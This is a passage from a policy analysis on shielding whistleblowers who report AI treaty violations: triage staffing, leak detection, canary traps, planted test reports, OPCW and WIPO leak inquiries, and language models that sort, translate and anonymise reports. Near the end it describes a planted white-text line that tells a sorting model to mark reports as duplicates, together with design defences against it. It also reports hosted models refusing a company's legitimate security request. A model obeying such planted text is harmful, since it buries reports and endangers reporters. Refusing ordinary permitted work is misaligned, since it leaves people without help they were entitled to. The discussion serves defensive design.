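None of this stops the case officer from photographing the screen. The unit could let officers open raw reports only in one room, where a guard faces them and can see their hands but not their screens. One guard could watch several officers and would notice a phone or a notebook.

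### How many people this takes

Suppose the unit receives 300 reports a month, each takes an officer 3 hours to read and handle, and each officer has 120 working hours a month for this. Assigning one officer to each report requires 300 × 3 ÷ 120 = 7.5 officers, and assigning two requires 15. The unit in the earlier examples has 12 case officers, so it could assign one officer to each report but not two.

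Giving only some reports a second reader takes much less staff time. Suppose 60 of the 300 reports go forward and the officers want to close the other 240. In 60 of those 240, the reporter stated on the web form that they had seen a serious violation themselves. A second officer reads all 60, plus a random fifth of the remaining 180. The reporter's own entries on the form determine which reports are always read twice, because an insider could otherwise avoid the check by describing a serious report as trivial. For half of the 60 reports that go forward, the reporter doesn't confirm the list of claims, so a second officer compares those 30 lists with the raw reports.

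| Task | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| First reading of 300 reports | 900 |
| Second reading of 60 serious reports before closing | 180 |
| Second reading of 36 other reports before closing | 108 |
| Checking 30 lists of claims, at one hour each | 30 |
| Total | 1,218 |

This arrangement takes about 10 people, and 126 reports get a second reader instead of 300. The random sample protects less well than the full check, because an insider who buries one ordinary report has a 20 percent chance of being caught, rising to 67 percent if he buries five.

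Real regulators receive far more than 300 reports a month. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in its 2025 financial year, according to the law firm Phillips & Cohen. At 3 hours per reading, it would take about 56 people to read each tip once, or 113 to read each twice. The 30 to 50 staff that Beri and Baker mention would have 1.6 to 2.7 hours per tip, which is too little for one reading at that pace, let alone two.

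But the totals are misleading. Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* reports that two people sent about 14,000 of the tips in 2024, and everyone else sent about 11,000. Reading those 14,000 at 3 hours each would take 29 people a year, or 58 if two people had to read every tip. A state named in a report could deliberately flood the triage unit in the same way, and an insider could then close the engineer's report as spam. The unit could group messages that clearly come from one sender and have one officer skim them, while a second officer reads a random sample. A state that used hundreds of false identities would be much harder to deal with.

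### An urgent report at night

If the engineer's message about guards searching her desk arrives at two in the morning, someone has to be there to read it. Keeping one case officer on duty at all hours takes about 730 hours a month, or the working time of 6.1 people. Two would take 12.2 people, more than the whole unit has. One officer could cover the night and work on his own cases while he waits, but the unit doesn't have enough staff to put a second officer beside him.

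The second person can be a key holder on call at home, who approves the opening by phone and never sees the message. Another key holder should be on call too, so that an insider can't get the report to himself by waiting until one person is asleep. Where possible, the duty officer should be the person already chosen as the second reader for the engineer's case, so that an emergency doesn't add a third reader.

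If neither key holder answers within, say, 15 minutes, the officer should be able to open the new message alone. The US Air Force also permits exceptions when an emergency immediately threatens people or the weapon, and staff must report each exception afterwards. It doesn't count exercises as emergencies. In the triage unit, the exception would cover only the new message and a reply about the engineer's safety. The officer could not open the engineer's earlier report, print anything or close the case before the next day's review.

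## Finding a leak and responding to it

The inspectorate will rarely catch anyone passing on a report, so it has to infer a leak from what a state or company does afterwards. If guards search an engineer's desk after she sends in a report, someone in the triage unit may have betrayed her, or the search may be one her employer does every month.

### What a leak looks like from outside

Suppose the engineer writes that her company has questioned her. She may have copied a file on a monitored computer or confided in a friend who told the company, or the company may be doing a routine security review. The best clue is who else it questioned. On the numbers assumed earlier, 120 people knew about the training run and 25 knew about the cooling fault. If the company questions all 120, it may have seen only the clean copy, or guessed from the inspection that somebody had talked. If it questions only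 the 25, a reader of the raw report may have leaked it. But a company might also question those 25 to find out why the cooling failed, so the inspectorate needs to know what the company asked them.

Finding nothing at a site is weak evidence of a leak, because the If Anyone Builds It draft gives the state 24 hours' notice, which is enough time to stop a run and hide some of the traces. A run that stops before the notice is more suspicious, and power records can show when it stopped. In a hypothetical case, a case officer opens the report on 1 May, power use at the site drops on 8 May, when only the triage unit knows about the report, and the Executive Council receives the clean copy on 15 May. The run may also have finished on its own. If it was equally likely to end on any day in a 90-day period, there was a 16 percent chance that it would end in those 14 days without a leak.

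Governments sometimes reveal that they have seen confidential information by repeating it in public. In April 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read from a confidential laboratory report produced for the OPCW's investigation into the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter. Lavrov said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating chemical, and suggested it was the poison. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), the OPCW then explained that the BZ came from a control sample, which it used to check the laboratories' work. Nobody could have learned about the BZ by investigating the poisoning, so Moscow must have had information from the laboratory report. This did not prove that there was an insider, because Russia could have got the information by hacking. Four Russian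 intelligence agents had tried to hack into the OPCW's wifi from a car park next to its headquarters the day before Lavrov spoke.

Another example from the same source is less convincing. On 26 April 2019, Russia sent the OPCW a letter about two gas cylinders found after an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The letter's points closely resembled those in an OPCW inspector's assessment, which was unpublished at the time but appeared on a website about two weeks later. Russia may have seen the assessment, but its own engineers could have reached similar conclusions from photographs of the cylinders.

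The engineer's government can learn nearly everything about the cooling fault from her company, so a well-informed question about hall 4 is weak evidence of a leak. But the company knows that it used 2,000 chips, and the case officer made up the figure of 1,500 in the clean copy to protect the engineer. If the government asks why anyone suspects "1,500 chips", it has probably seen the clean copy.

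### Giving each recipient a different copy

An investigator can plant such details by giving each recipient a slightly different text and recording who received which version. Spy novelists call this a canary trap. The investigator can change several phrases in the clean copy of the engineer's report without affecting its meaning.

| Place in the text | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
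| Number of chips | "At least 1,500" | "1,500 or more" |
| Declared use | "declares as serving customers" | "says are serving customers" |
| Duration | "a month or more" | "at least a month" |
| Confidence | "has moderate confidence in this" | "holds this with moderate confidence" |

If four phrases in a document can each be worded in two ways, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible versions. A state that quotes all four phrases reveals which version it has seen, but if it quotes only one, eight versions remain possible.

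A careful state will paraphrase, which removes marks in the wording. Factual differences survive paraphrasing, so the investigator could give each inspector a different provisional date for the visit and see which date the company prepares for. This method may not work for long, because inspectors will probably compare diaries. The investigator must not vary the facts that support the finding, such as the number of chips.

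Giving each reader a differently worded copy works less well inside the triage unit, because nobody may alter the raw report and its readers can pass on a sentence from memory. The software could still vary the line breaks on each reader's screen, which would show whose screen a leaked photograph came from.

Even a perfect match identifies only the copy, not who leaked it. A hacker or a colleague may have stolen it from the recipient. An insider who knew which marks were in a colleague's copy could leak that version to frame the colleague. Someone outside the unit should therefore prepare the versions and keep the list of who received each one.

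### Planting false reports

To test a case officer, an investigator can send an invented report through the web form, have the supervisor assign it to that officer, and watch whether the state reacts. Suppose an insider passes on a share q of the reports he reads, and the inspectorate notices a leak with probability d. Each planted report then exposes him with probability qd and fails to do so with probability 1 − qd. If the reports are independent, all m of them fail with probability (1 − qd)ᵐ, so the chance that at least one exposes him is

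1 − (1 − qd)ᵐ.

Assume that the insider passes on 10 percent of the reports he reads (q = 0.1) and that each planted report he passes on has a 30 percent chance of exposing him (d = 0.3). Then 20 planted reports (m = 20) have about a 46 percent chance of exposing him, and a 90 percent chance would take 76. If he passes on only 2 percent of what he reads, 20 planted reports have an 11 percent chance of exposing him.

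Testing all 12 case officers with 20 reports each would take 240 reports and, at 3 hours a report, 720 hours of work, or half of one officer's year. An officer who had a 2 percent chance of being compromised before the test would still have a 1.1 percent chance if none of his 20 reports provoked a reaction.

A reaction doesn't prove much either. Suppose that after each planted report there is a 1 percent chance that the state coincidentally does something that looks like a reaction. Over 20 reports, 18 percent of loyal officers would then set off at least one alarm, compared with 56 percent of compromised ones. Since most officers are loyal, only about 6 percent of the officers who set off an alarm would be compromised. An alarm would therefore justify testing the officer again and giving his sensitive cases to someone else, but not accusing him.

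The insider may also ignore reports that don't concern the state he works for. A useful test therefore has to accuse that state or one of its companies, and this could harm real people. Suppose a planted report claims that a technician at a Shenzhen data centre saw a secret training run. If the report leaks, the Chinese authorities may look for the technician and arrest someone who fits the description. The inspectorate would then have exposed a person who never wrote to it to the harm that the triage unit exists to prevent.

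Inventing a company would avoid this, but the state could quickly find out that the company doesn't exist and warn the insider. A real company could volunteer for the test, but companies are most likely to volunteer in countries where a suspected whistleblower is in little danger, and those countries are the least likely to have placed an insider. Planting false information about the inspectorate's own plans, such as a routine visit next Thursday, would be safer because it accuses nobody. But case officers are not supposed to see inspection plans, so the test would mainly cover other staff.

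If governments discover that the inspectorate plants false reports to find leakers, they can dismiss a true report as another test. The inspectorate should therefore plant reports only when it already has reason to suspect someone. An outside judge should approve each one and keep a sealed record of it, and the case should end before anything leaves the triage unit. The treaty could state that the inspectorate runs such tests, without giving dates, which might also deter some insiders.

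### The first day after a suspected leak

An investigator from outside the unit should take charge as soon as there is a serious suspicion. The response should go in this order:

1. Close the suspect's access to raw reports. Closing several officers' access at once, perhaps for maintenance, makes it less obvious who is under suspicion.
2. Copy the access logs, door records and messages to a place that the unit's administrators can't reach, and stop any automatic deletion.
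3. Warn the reporter through a route that the suspect can't see.
4. Work out which other reports the suspect may have exposed.
5. Find out what happened and who was responsible.
6. Tell member states.

The first two steps take minutes, and the inspectorate can easily reverse them if the suspicion is wrong. A warning is harder to take back because it may frighten the engineer into destroying files or leaving the country, and either could draw attention to her. But the inspectorate can't wait for proof, because a government that is looking for her could find her before an inquiry ends. An OPCW inquiry into leaks from its Douma investigation took seven months, from July 2019 to February 2020.

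The decision depends on how likely the leak is and how much each mistake would cost. If p is now the probability that the leak is real, F the harm of failing to warn her when it is real and W the harm of a false warning, the inspectorate should warn her when pF is greater than (1 − p)W. This is the same as

p > W ÷ (W + F).

If a missed warning is 20 times as harmful as a false one, the inspectorate should warn the engineer when the probability of a leak exceeds 1/21, or about 5 percent. It should tell her which details may have leaked and how sure it is, so that she can decide whether to leave, talk to a lawyer or carry on as usual.

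A reporter's case officer normally writes to her, but after a leak he may be the suspect. The web form should therefore give every reporter a second mailbox that only a protection officer outside the unit can write to. If that officer needs a translator, it must not be one who has already worked on the case.

The fourth step could involve hundreds of reports. In a unit that receives 300 reports a month, each of 12 case officers reads about 25 a month, or 300 a year. If the suspect passed on a tenth of a year's reports, about 30 reporters are in danger, but the inspectorate doesn't know which 30. It should start with reports about the state he is suspected of helping and about that state's intelligence partners, then work through the rest. It should also include any cases he may have heard about from colleagues.

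Investigators can spread the secret further by asking about it. If they ask 29 people, "Who knew about the cooling fault in hall 4?", up to 29 more people will know about it. They should refer to cases by number and ask about conduct, such as who printed what and when, before they ask about content.

The inspectorate tells member states last because one of them may have ordered the leak, and telling that state too early would reveal how much the inspectorate knows. But the head of the inspectorate might be tempted to hide an embarrassing leak forever. A fixed deadline for notifying member states of, say, 90 days would prevent this. The notice could include the fact that a breach occurred and the number of cases affected, without naming companies or countries.

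### When the reporter is anonymous

The inspectorate can't telephone someone whose name it doesn't know. A warning in the second mailbox helps only if the engineer logs in again, which she may have decided never to do.

The inspectorate could give a reporter a way to check for a warning without logging in. When she sends her report, the form shows her a random eight-digit number. Every day, the inspectorate publishes 50 numbers, nearly all of them decoys, alongside ordinary news on a busy page of its website. If her number appears, she knows she may be in danger. Her company can see that she visited the page but not which number she was looking for. The protection officer chooses the numbers, and the case officer never sees hers.

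If she doesn't look at the page either, the inspectorate can still make her harder to identify. It can remove more details from drafts it hasn't sent out yet, or inspect several sites in the same week so that hers doesn't stand out. It can also ask friendly governments to be ready to offer asylum to anyone from her company whom the state accuses of reporting. The offer has to include colleagues who reported nothing, since the state may arrest the wrong person.

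Deciding whether to go ahead with the inspection is harder. If the state already knows about the report, waiting gives it time to remove the evidence and may do little to protect the engineer. But an immediate inspection could confirm a suspicion that the state was about to drop. The inspectorate should follow her wishes if it can reach her. If it can't, and her life or freedom is at risk, it should first look for evidence that could justify the visit without her report.

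### Dismissal, immunity and prosecution

Staff of international bodies usually have immunity from prosecution for what they do in their official role, so that governments can't use the courts to control them. The head of the organisation can normally waive this immunity. Under the confidentiality annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's director-general must discipline staff who break the confidentiality rules and may waive their immunity in serious cases.

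It matters which country would prosecute a case officer from the triage unit. If he leaked the engineer's report to his own government, that government might protect him or hold a show trial. It might also invent charges against an honest officer who refused to help. The inspectorate should therefore waive immunity only for a named offence in a named court, usually in the host country, and the treaty should require the host to make leaking a report a crime. A public trial could also reveal what the engineer wrote, so judges would need the power to hear some evidence in private.

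Dismissal avoids a criminal trial but still requires strong proof. The tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) set aside the European Patent Office's dismissal of an employee accused of offences including disclosing confidential material. According to Kluwer Patent Blog, the office had not shown that it had applied the right standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The UN Dispute Tribunal (2025), which hears complaints from UN staff, also checks that a punishment is proportionate and that the employer respected the employee's rights. A reaction to one planted report would fall far short of these standards. Until it has proof, the inspectorate should do no more than move the officer to other work on full pay.

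None of these punishments applies to a government that ordered the leak. The OPCW has a commission for confidentiality disputes, and the annex assigns it breaches that involve both the organisation and a member state. The commission had 20 members when it first met (OPCW, 1997). Governments nominate them, but they serve in a personal capacity. More than 20 years later, the OPCW's deputy head said the commission was ready to act "if called upon" (OPCW, 2018). An AI inspectorate could use a similar body to decide whether a state had recruited its staff, but 20 people nominated by governments should not see the engineer's report. A panel of three members could examine the evidence and give the others its findings.

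Two other rules in the annex would be dangerous for the triage unit. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so an engineer who went to prison because of a leak would have no claim against a body with the same rule. The inspectorate should have a fund for exposed reporters and their families. The second rule requires the director-general to open an investigation whenever a member state alleges a breach. If the inspectorate copied this, the engineer's government could allege a breach by citing a news story about her company, and force investigators to list everyone who had read her report.

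### The OPCW's inquiry into the Douma leak

Leak inquiries can also become a way to punish critics. People still disagree about whether this happened at the OPCW after the Douma attack, which killed dozens of people in April 2018. The OPCW's final report in March 2019 found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In May, a website published OPCW inspector Ian Henderson's assessment of the two cylinders found at the site. He thought someone had probably placed them by hand, which implied that rebels had staged the attack.

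The director-general, Fernando Arias, ordered an investigation. His deputy told member states that she led it with the help of outside investigators (Melono, 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*). The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) says the investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and a USB drive. Henderson had given the drive, which contained documents with the OPCW's highest classification, to university professors who were helping him. He had also shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to know. A second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had continued to discuss confidential information with staff after leaving the OPCW in 2018.

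The report called these breaches deliberate and serious. It stressed that neither man had seen most of the later evidence and that both had refused to cooperate with the inquiry. But the investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had given the assessment to the website. An inquiry may be unable to trace a leak when that many people have handled the document.

Whelan (2026) gives a very different account in The Grayzone, an outlet that has campaigned for the inspectors. He says he first took his concerns to Arias privately because the final report left out the views of German toxicologists, who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. In August 2019 he asked two former colleagues to help him reach Arias. They passed his email to the director-general's office, which told them "to not engage with this person". Whelan says he learned the same day that he was a suspect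 in the leak inquiry. Maté (2026) writes in *‘Highly Protected’*, another Grayzone article, that one of the allegations against Whelan concerned two letters to Arias himself, which contained classified information from the toxicologists.

Whelan appealed to the ILO tribunal. According to Almassian's *Whistleblower Vindicated*, the tribunal set aside the OPCW's disciplinary decisions, found that the OPCW had not properly informed him of the charges, and awarded him €20,000 in damages and €2,000 in costs. The tribunal did not decide what had happened in Douma. Al-Bab, which strongly criticises the inspectors, points out that the final report addressed most of the material they accused the OPCW of suppressing, and that a later OPCW investigation blamed a Syrian air force helicopter.

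The USB drive is strong evidence that Henderson broke the rules, and the tribunal's decision is strong evidence that the OPCW treated Whelan unfairly, but neither settles the scientific dispute. The inquiry would have been more credible if Arias had controlled less of it. He ordered it, his deputy led it and he imposed the penalty, even though Whelan had complained about a report that Arias's own organisation had published.

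In April 2020, Syria, the accused state, sent the OPCW formal questions about the leak inquiry (OPCW 2020). It asked the OPCW to answer as soon as possible and to publish the questions. The engineer's government could send the triage unit similar questions, and each answer might narrow that government's search. The inspectorate should publish its findings on how it handled a leak, but it shouldn't answer a reported state's questions about who read which report.

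### Secret DNA tests at a UN agency

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency for patents and trademarks, had a dispute over a search for whoever wrote anonymous letters attacking Francis Gurry, who was running to become its head. *Member States Seek Details Of UN Investigation On Alleged Misconduct At WIPO* (New, 2016) reports that in late 2007 unidentified people took belongings that carried the DNA of three staff members, and that the Swiss police had the belongings tested.

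The police later tested the suspected staff formally, after their immunity was temporarily waived, and cleared them. Fox News' *Top American official charges U.N. patent organization chief with serious violations* reports that one of the staff then obtained the laboratory reports and discovered the earlier tests. James Pooley, the most senior American at WIPO, called the taking of the samples a burglary. WIPO's staff council complained that the samples had been taken without a waiver of immunity (The Register, 2015).

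UN investigators found strong indications that Gurry had a direct interest in the results, but no evidence that he was involved in taking the samples. He denied any involvement. The Swiss police probably knew who had given them the samples but refused to cooperate, according to Fox News' *Autocratic UN agency head broke rules with sensitive cybersecurity contract award*. Gurry received the full UN report, including the names of witnesses against him, months before member states got a heavily censored version, according to the same article. The member states closed the case without further action in October 2016 (WIPO, 2016).

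After a leak, the triage unit's managers may also feel they have to find the culprit by any means. The inspectorate's rules should list what investigators may search and require a judge's approval before they examine anyone's phone, home or body. The rules also need to protect witnesses from the accused. A summary of the evidence is usually enough for an accused officer to defend himself. If the case depends on one witness's word, a tribunal may have to choose between hearing that witness and dropping the charge.

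### Who should investigate the unit

The people who run the triage unit should not investigate it, and neither should the head of the inspectorate, who may want to avoid a scandal. The appointments board could choose an independent investigator for a single long term, with a budget that the head can't cut. The investigator could read all the logs but would open a raw report only when the logs were not enough. WIPO's *Investigation Policy* separates the people who establish the facts from those who start disciplinary proceedings. The inspectorate should do the same, and let a tribunal decide serious penalties.

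The unit's own whistleblowers need someone other than the investigator to go to, because the investigator may be looking for a leak when they come forward. Suppose a case officer believes that his supervisor has buried the engineer's report. To prove it, he has to show somebody what she wrote, which the secrecy rules would normally forbid. A panel of three retired judges could hear such complaints, and telling the panel should never count as a breach. The protection should cover anyone who raises a concern, whether or not they call themselves a whistleblower. According to a United Nations document (2020), Arias said the Douma inspectors were not whistleblowers, and one dissenting inspector said the same about himself.

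A tribunal's award often comes too late to replace such a panel. Whelan's case took about six years. *A Tribunal Judgment Throws Light on a Deeper Management Issue at UNJSPF* (Tom, 2025) describes a 2025 ruling in which a UN tribunal found that the UN's pension fund had dismissed an investment officer in retaliation for raising the alarm about risky policy changes. The tribunal ordered the fund to reinstate the investment officer or pay two years' salary, and to pay $40,000 in either case. Money would not help the engineer if her report had stayed buried while the case of the officer who complained went through the courts. The panel should therefore be able to reopen her case within days and suspend any dismissal of that officer.

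A real insider could abuse these protections by filing a complaint as soon as he came under suspicion. The panel could stop the inspectorate from dismissing him, but it should not be able to restore his access to raw reports until the investigator has finished.

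## Using AI models to read reports in place of people

Someone who never sees the engineer's report can't leak it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could do part of the reading, leaving fewer staff whose families a state could threaten. But whoever trained the model or runs the machine it works on could gain control over the reports.

### Four tasks a model could take over

Sorting is the easiest task to hand over to a model. The model reads the whole report and fills in a few entries from fixed lists, such as the accused state, the kind of violation and whether the reporter is in danger. A duty officer would then no longer have to open reports whose authors left the accused state blank. The model should rank reports but never close them, because a model that misjudges one report may misjudge every report of that kind, while a human insider has to suppress reports one at a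 time.

Machine translation would help the electrician most, because few people outside his country read his language. The case officer couldn't check the translation, and a wrong number could ruin the case. Chinese speakers count large numbers in units of ten thousand, so a translation error could turn 20,000 chips into 2,000. Reporters can catch such errors when the system sends them the list of claims to confirm. If a reporter doesn't reply, a human translator can check the few sentences the finding depends on. Models may also be weak in a language with few speakers, so the unit should test them on published texts first.

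Software that looks for links between reports can use a fuller index than a human analyst would get. A model could extract dates, equipment and locations from each report, including hall 4 and 14 March, and a program could compare them across all cases and return only pairs of case numbers. Nobody should be able to browse or search this index, because a search for "cooling fault" would identify the engineer.

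A model can also draft the clean copy and then try to re-identify people from it. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) suggests using re-identification models to check a text before release. The case officer must still compare the draft with the original, which the release officer never sees. The draft shouldn't show where the model removed text. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) points out that visible gaps mark a document as sensitive and may attract attackers.

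| Task | What a person must still read | Who can inspect the input | Who can inspect the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Every report before anyone closes it | Case officer | Intake clerk and supervisor |
| Translation | The sentences a finding depends on | Case officer, and a translator for those sentences | Case officer, and the reporter for the list of claims |
| Finding links | The matching passages | Each case officer, for his own case only | The two case officers and the supervisor |
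| Clean copy | The draft next to the original | Case officer | Case officer and release officer |

The model's logs could contain a second copy of every report, so the unit should encrypt the logs with the same kind of split key it uses for the reports.

### How much identifying detail survives

To write a clean copy, a model has to recognise which details would identify the engineer. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools on invented transcripts of medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations. The transcripts were based on 100 synthetic profiles that follow US population data. A model then tried to recover personal details from the cleaned text. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details that fewer than five people in the US would match them.

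Averaged across the tools, the attack still succeeded after cleaning on 44 percent of texts that had stated the details plainly and 69 percent of those that had put them in unusual ways. GPT-4.1, with a prompt from the AI company Anthropic, did better than most tools, lowering the attack's success rates to 26 and 58 percent. Where the text implied the details without stating them, cleaning lowered the rate only from 32 to 28 percent. The engineer's report contains clues of this kind, such as the word "we".

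Tools that remove identifying details work much better when they are given a list of the kinds of detail to look for. One tool, which rewrites a text repeatedly, left only 2 percent of people identifiable from plainly stated details when it had the full list of 15 kinds, but 44 percent when it had five of them. Nobody could write such a list for the triage unit in advance, because whether a detail such as a cooling fault identifies someone depends on how many people knew about it.

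Attackers with web access are more dangerous. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people, and the best models named the right person in about 48 percent of them. Wen and Li then compared defences on 143 interviews in which at least one model had named the right person, so the rates below are higher than they would be for the full set.

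| Treatment of the text | Correct identifications, average of 12 attackers |
|---|---|
| No further treatment | 75.1% |
| Software masks names and similar terms | 62.0% |
| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% |
| A small trained model picks out risky passages for removal | 35.1% |
| Plausible false details replace true ones | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one attacker still identified 85.3 percent of the people. Using false details worked best on average, but it would make the clean copy untrue. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), small enough to run on modest hardware, did almost as well by removing risky passages. The inspectorate could train a similar model on invented reports.

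None of these rates transfers directly to a technical report from a small team. Krčo and colleagues measured how well details such as birth date and marital status single out one American among hundreds of millions. The engineer's government has to find one employee among 400, and the detail that identifies her is a cooling fault, which a standard tool isn't designed to treat as personal. Wen and Li's attackers searched public web pages for people who had chosen to describe themselves online. The engineer may have left few such traces, but her company has duty rosters and message logs that no web search would find. A clean copy that passes either test could therefore still expose her.

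### Naming an author from the text alone

A whistleblower's writing style can reveal who they are, as can the content of their report. *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) presents a tool for cleaning reports to reduce both risks. Models have since become very good at recognising authors.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of suspects or samples of anyone's writing. The test closest to the engineer's case used 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in the study, named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names, so the model can't have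 memorised the answers.

The model identified people whose other writing was probably in its training data. It correctly named the author of 76 percent of reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none of those by people it rated as unknown. On recently published texts, 87 percent of the answers it gave with at least 25 percent confidence were right, so a state would often know which answers to trust.

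An engineer who has published nothing would be fairly safe from this test, but her employer has years of her messages and a short list of suspects. Desai and colleagues did not test that situation. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, point out that matching gets easier as the number of candidates falls. Even on the open web, their system identified 226 of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and about 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Running it cost $1 to $4 per person. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide. The system also identified 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews, though the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

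Writing style identifies an author more reliably when the facts in a report narrow the list of possible authors. Suppose the style of a passage is 50 times as likely if the engineer wrote it as if any particular colleague did. Among the 120 people who knew about the training run, this raises the probability that she is the author from under 1 percent to 50 ÷ (50 + 119), or about 30 percent. Among the 25 who knew about the cooling fault, the probability is 50 ÷ (50 + 24), or about 68 percent.

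An insider therefore no longer has to understand a report to expose its author. A case officer might know that the cooling fault matters, but an administrator who sees one page for ten seconds can photograph it and ask a model who wrote it. A remembered sentence is probably less useful for matching style, since short texts are harder to attribute than long ones. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed only 14 percent of 29 stories under 500 words, compared with 43 percent of 30 stories over 4,000 words. The unit should still count anyone who has seen the original wording as a full reader.

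Rewording a report makes its author somewhat harder to identify. After a model paraphrased a set of 398 confidential reviews by six people, the accuracy of two other authorship tests fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent. The triage unit could have a model reword each report on arrival, and the case officer would open the original only when the exact words mattered. This would help disguise the engineer's writing style, but the reworded report would still contain her secret about hall 4.

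A whistleblower could also reword the report herself before sending it, but if she uses a hosted chatbot, she may be giving the text to her employer. The sorting model must not treat text reworded by an AI as spam, because careful whistleblowers will send it.

### Who supplies and runs the model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so using one sends the engineer's words outside the inspectorate. The developer's employees might be able to read them, and a government might order the developer to hand them over. Desai and colleagues sent their providers only the text of each review, without names or other identifying data. This was sensible, but their results show that the text alone is often enough to identify the writer.

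Hosted models may also refuse to help. When Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, was attacked, it asked hosted models for help, but they refused because of their safety rules, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. A report on how a company tampered with its chips might trigger a similar refusal.

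An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. If the inspectorate ran one on its own machines with no outside connection, the model would send nothing to its developer, but it would be somewhat less capable than the best hosted models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index that the researcher Sebastian Raschka tracks, compared with 368 for Fable 5.2. A hosted model had reached 337 three months earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

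The gap widens if the inspectorate has little hardware. In September, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the leader on another index, and the best that fits on one chip was 23 points behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. One recommended set-up for the full Kimi K3 uses 64 or more chips. At the assumed $30,000 each, 64 would cost about $1.9 million, which an inspectorate could probably afford.

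A delay of three months matters little for sorting but more for testing clean copies, because the reported state can attack them with the best model available. On the conference reviews, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model though not the strongest, identified 5 percent of the authors, and Fable 5.2 identified 55 percent. If the unit's own model fails to identify the engineer, a better one may still succeed. The unit could measure the difference by having volunteers write invented reports and testing hosted models on them.

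Running the model in-house doesn't remove the influence of its developers, who could have trained it to rank reports about them as unimportant. The strongest open models are overwhelmingly Chinese, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), and most of the leading hosted ones are American. Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains, so the inspectorate couldn't check what the model had learned from. Tech.eu describes a Swiss public model whose makers released the data and training code, and the unit could use it to check stronger models.

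The unit could also run both an American and a Chinese open model, and have a person read any report on which they disagree. Pairing officers from rival states makes exposure more likely, but two models on an isolated machine can't contact either government. But the models may miss the same things. Three models that Desai and colleagues tested wrongly attributed at least 89 percent of texts by Kimi K3 and another Chinese model to Anthropic's Claude. This fits Anthropic's claim that Chinese developers trained their models on Claude's output.

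A reporter can also try to manipulate the model. Suppose a state sends a false report with a line in white text that tells the model to mark all reports about a certain site as duplicates. The model may follow that line because it receives both its instructions and the report as text. The system should therefore process one report at a time, keep no memory of it afterwards, and accept from the model only entries on the fixed lists. A hidden line could then corrupt the entries for the report that contains it, but not those for the engineer's report.

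Administrators are the hardest people to stop relying on. The split key stops them from reading stored reports, but a model ordinarily needs unencrypted text, so whoever controls its machine can copy what it reads. An administrator could also ask the unit's model who wrote a report. Three open-weight models named 15 to 28 percent of the people in Wen and Li's interviews without web search. Telling a model not to identify anyone is weak protection, because in 37 percent of cases where models withheld a name under such an instruction, they had already found it while searching.

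### Eight readers compared with two and an administrator

If people do all the work on a foreign-language report, eight of them read the original: two case officers, two translators, a sorter, an analyst who looks for links, an editor who writes the clean copy and a checker. If models replace everyone except the two case officers, one administrator gains access through the machine. The table assumes that each person independently has a 2 percent chance of being compromised, unless it gives another figure.

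| Arrangement | Chance that at least one person can leak the report |
|---|---|
| Eight human readers | 14.9% |
| Two readers and one administrator | 5.9% |
| Two readers and an administrator with a 10% chance of being compromised | 13.6% |
| Two readers and two administrators who can only get access together | 4.0% |
| Two readers, one administrator and ten employees of a hosting company | 23.1% |

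The models reduce the risk as long as the administrator's chance of being compromised stays below 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4 percent. That limit is not comfortably high, because a state would try harder to recruit an administrator than a translator. The comparison also assumes that the models work well enough that nobody else needs to read the original. If a human translator has to read the whole report, the risk with one administrator rises from 5.9 to 7.8 percent.

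The models might also save time. If they cut each reading from 3 hours to 2.4, the unit's 12 case officers could give all 300 monthly reports two readers.

But each officer would then see about 50 reports a month, while the administrator could see all 300. Three separate machines with different administrators would limit the damage from any one administrator to a third of the reports. The program that looks for links would still need entries from all three machines, so its administrator would have to work under the two-person rule.
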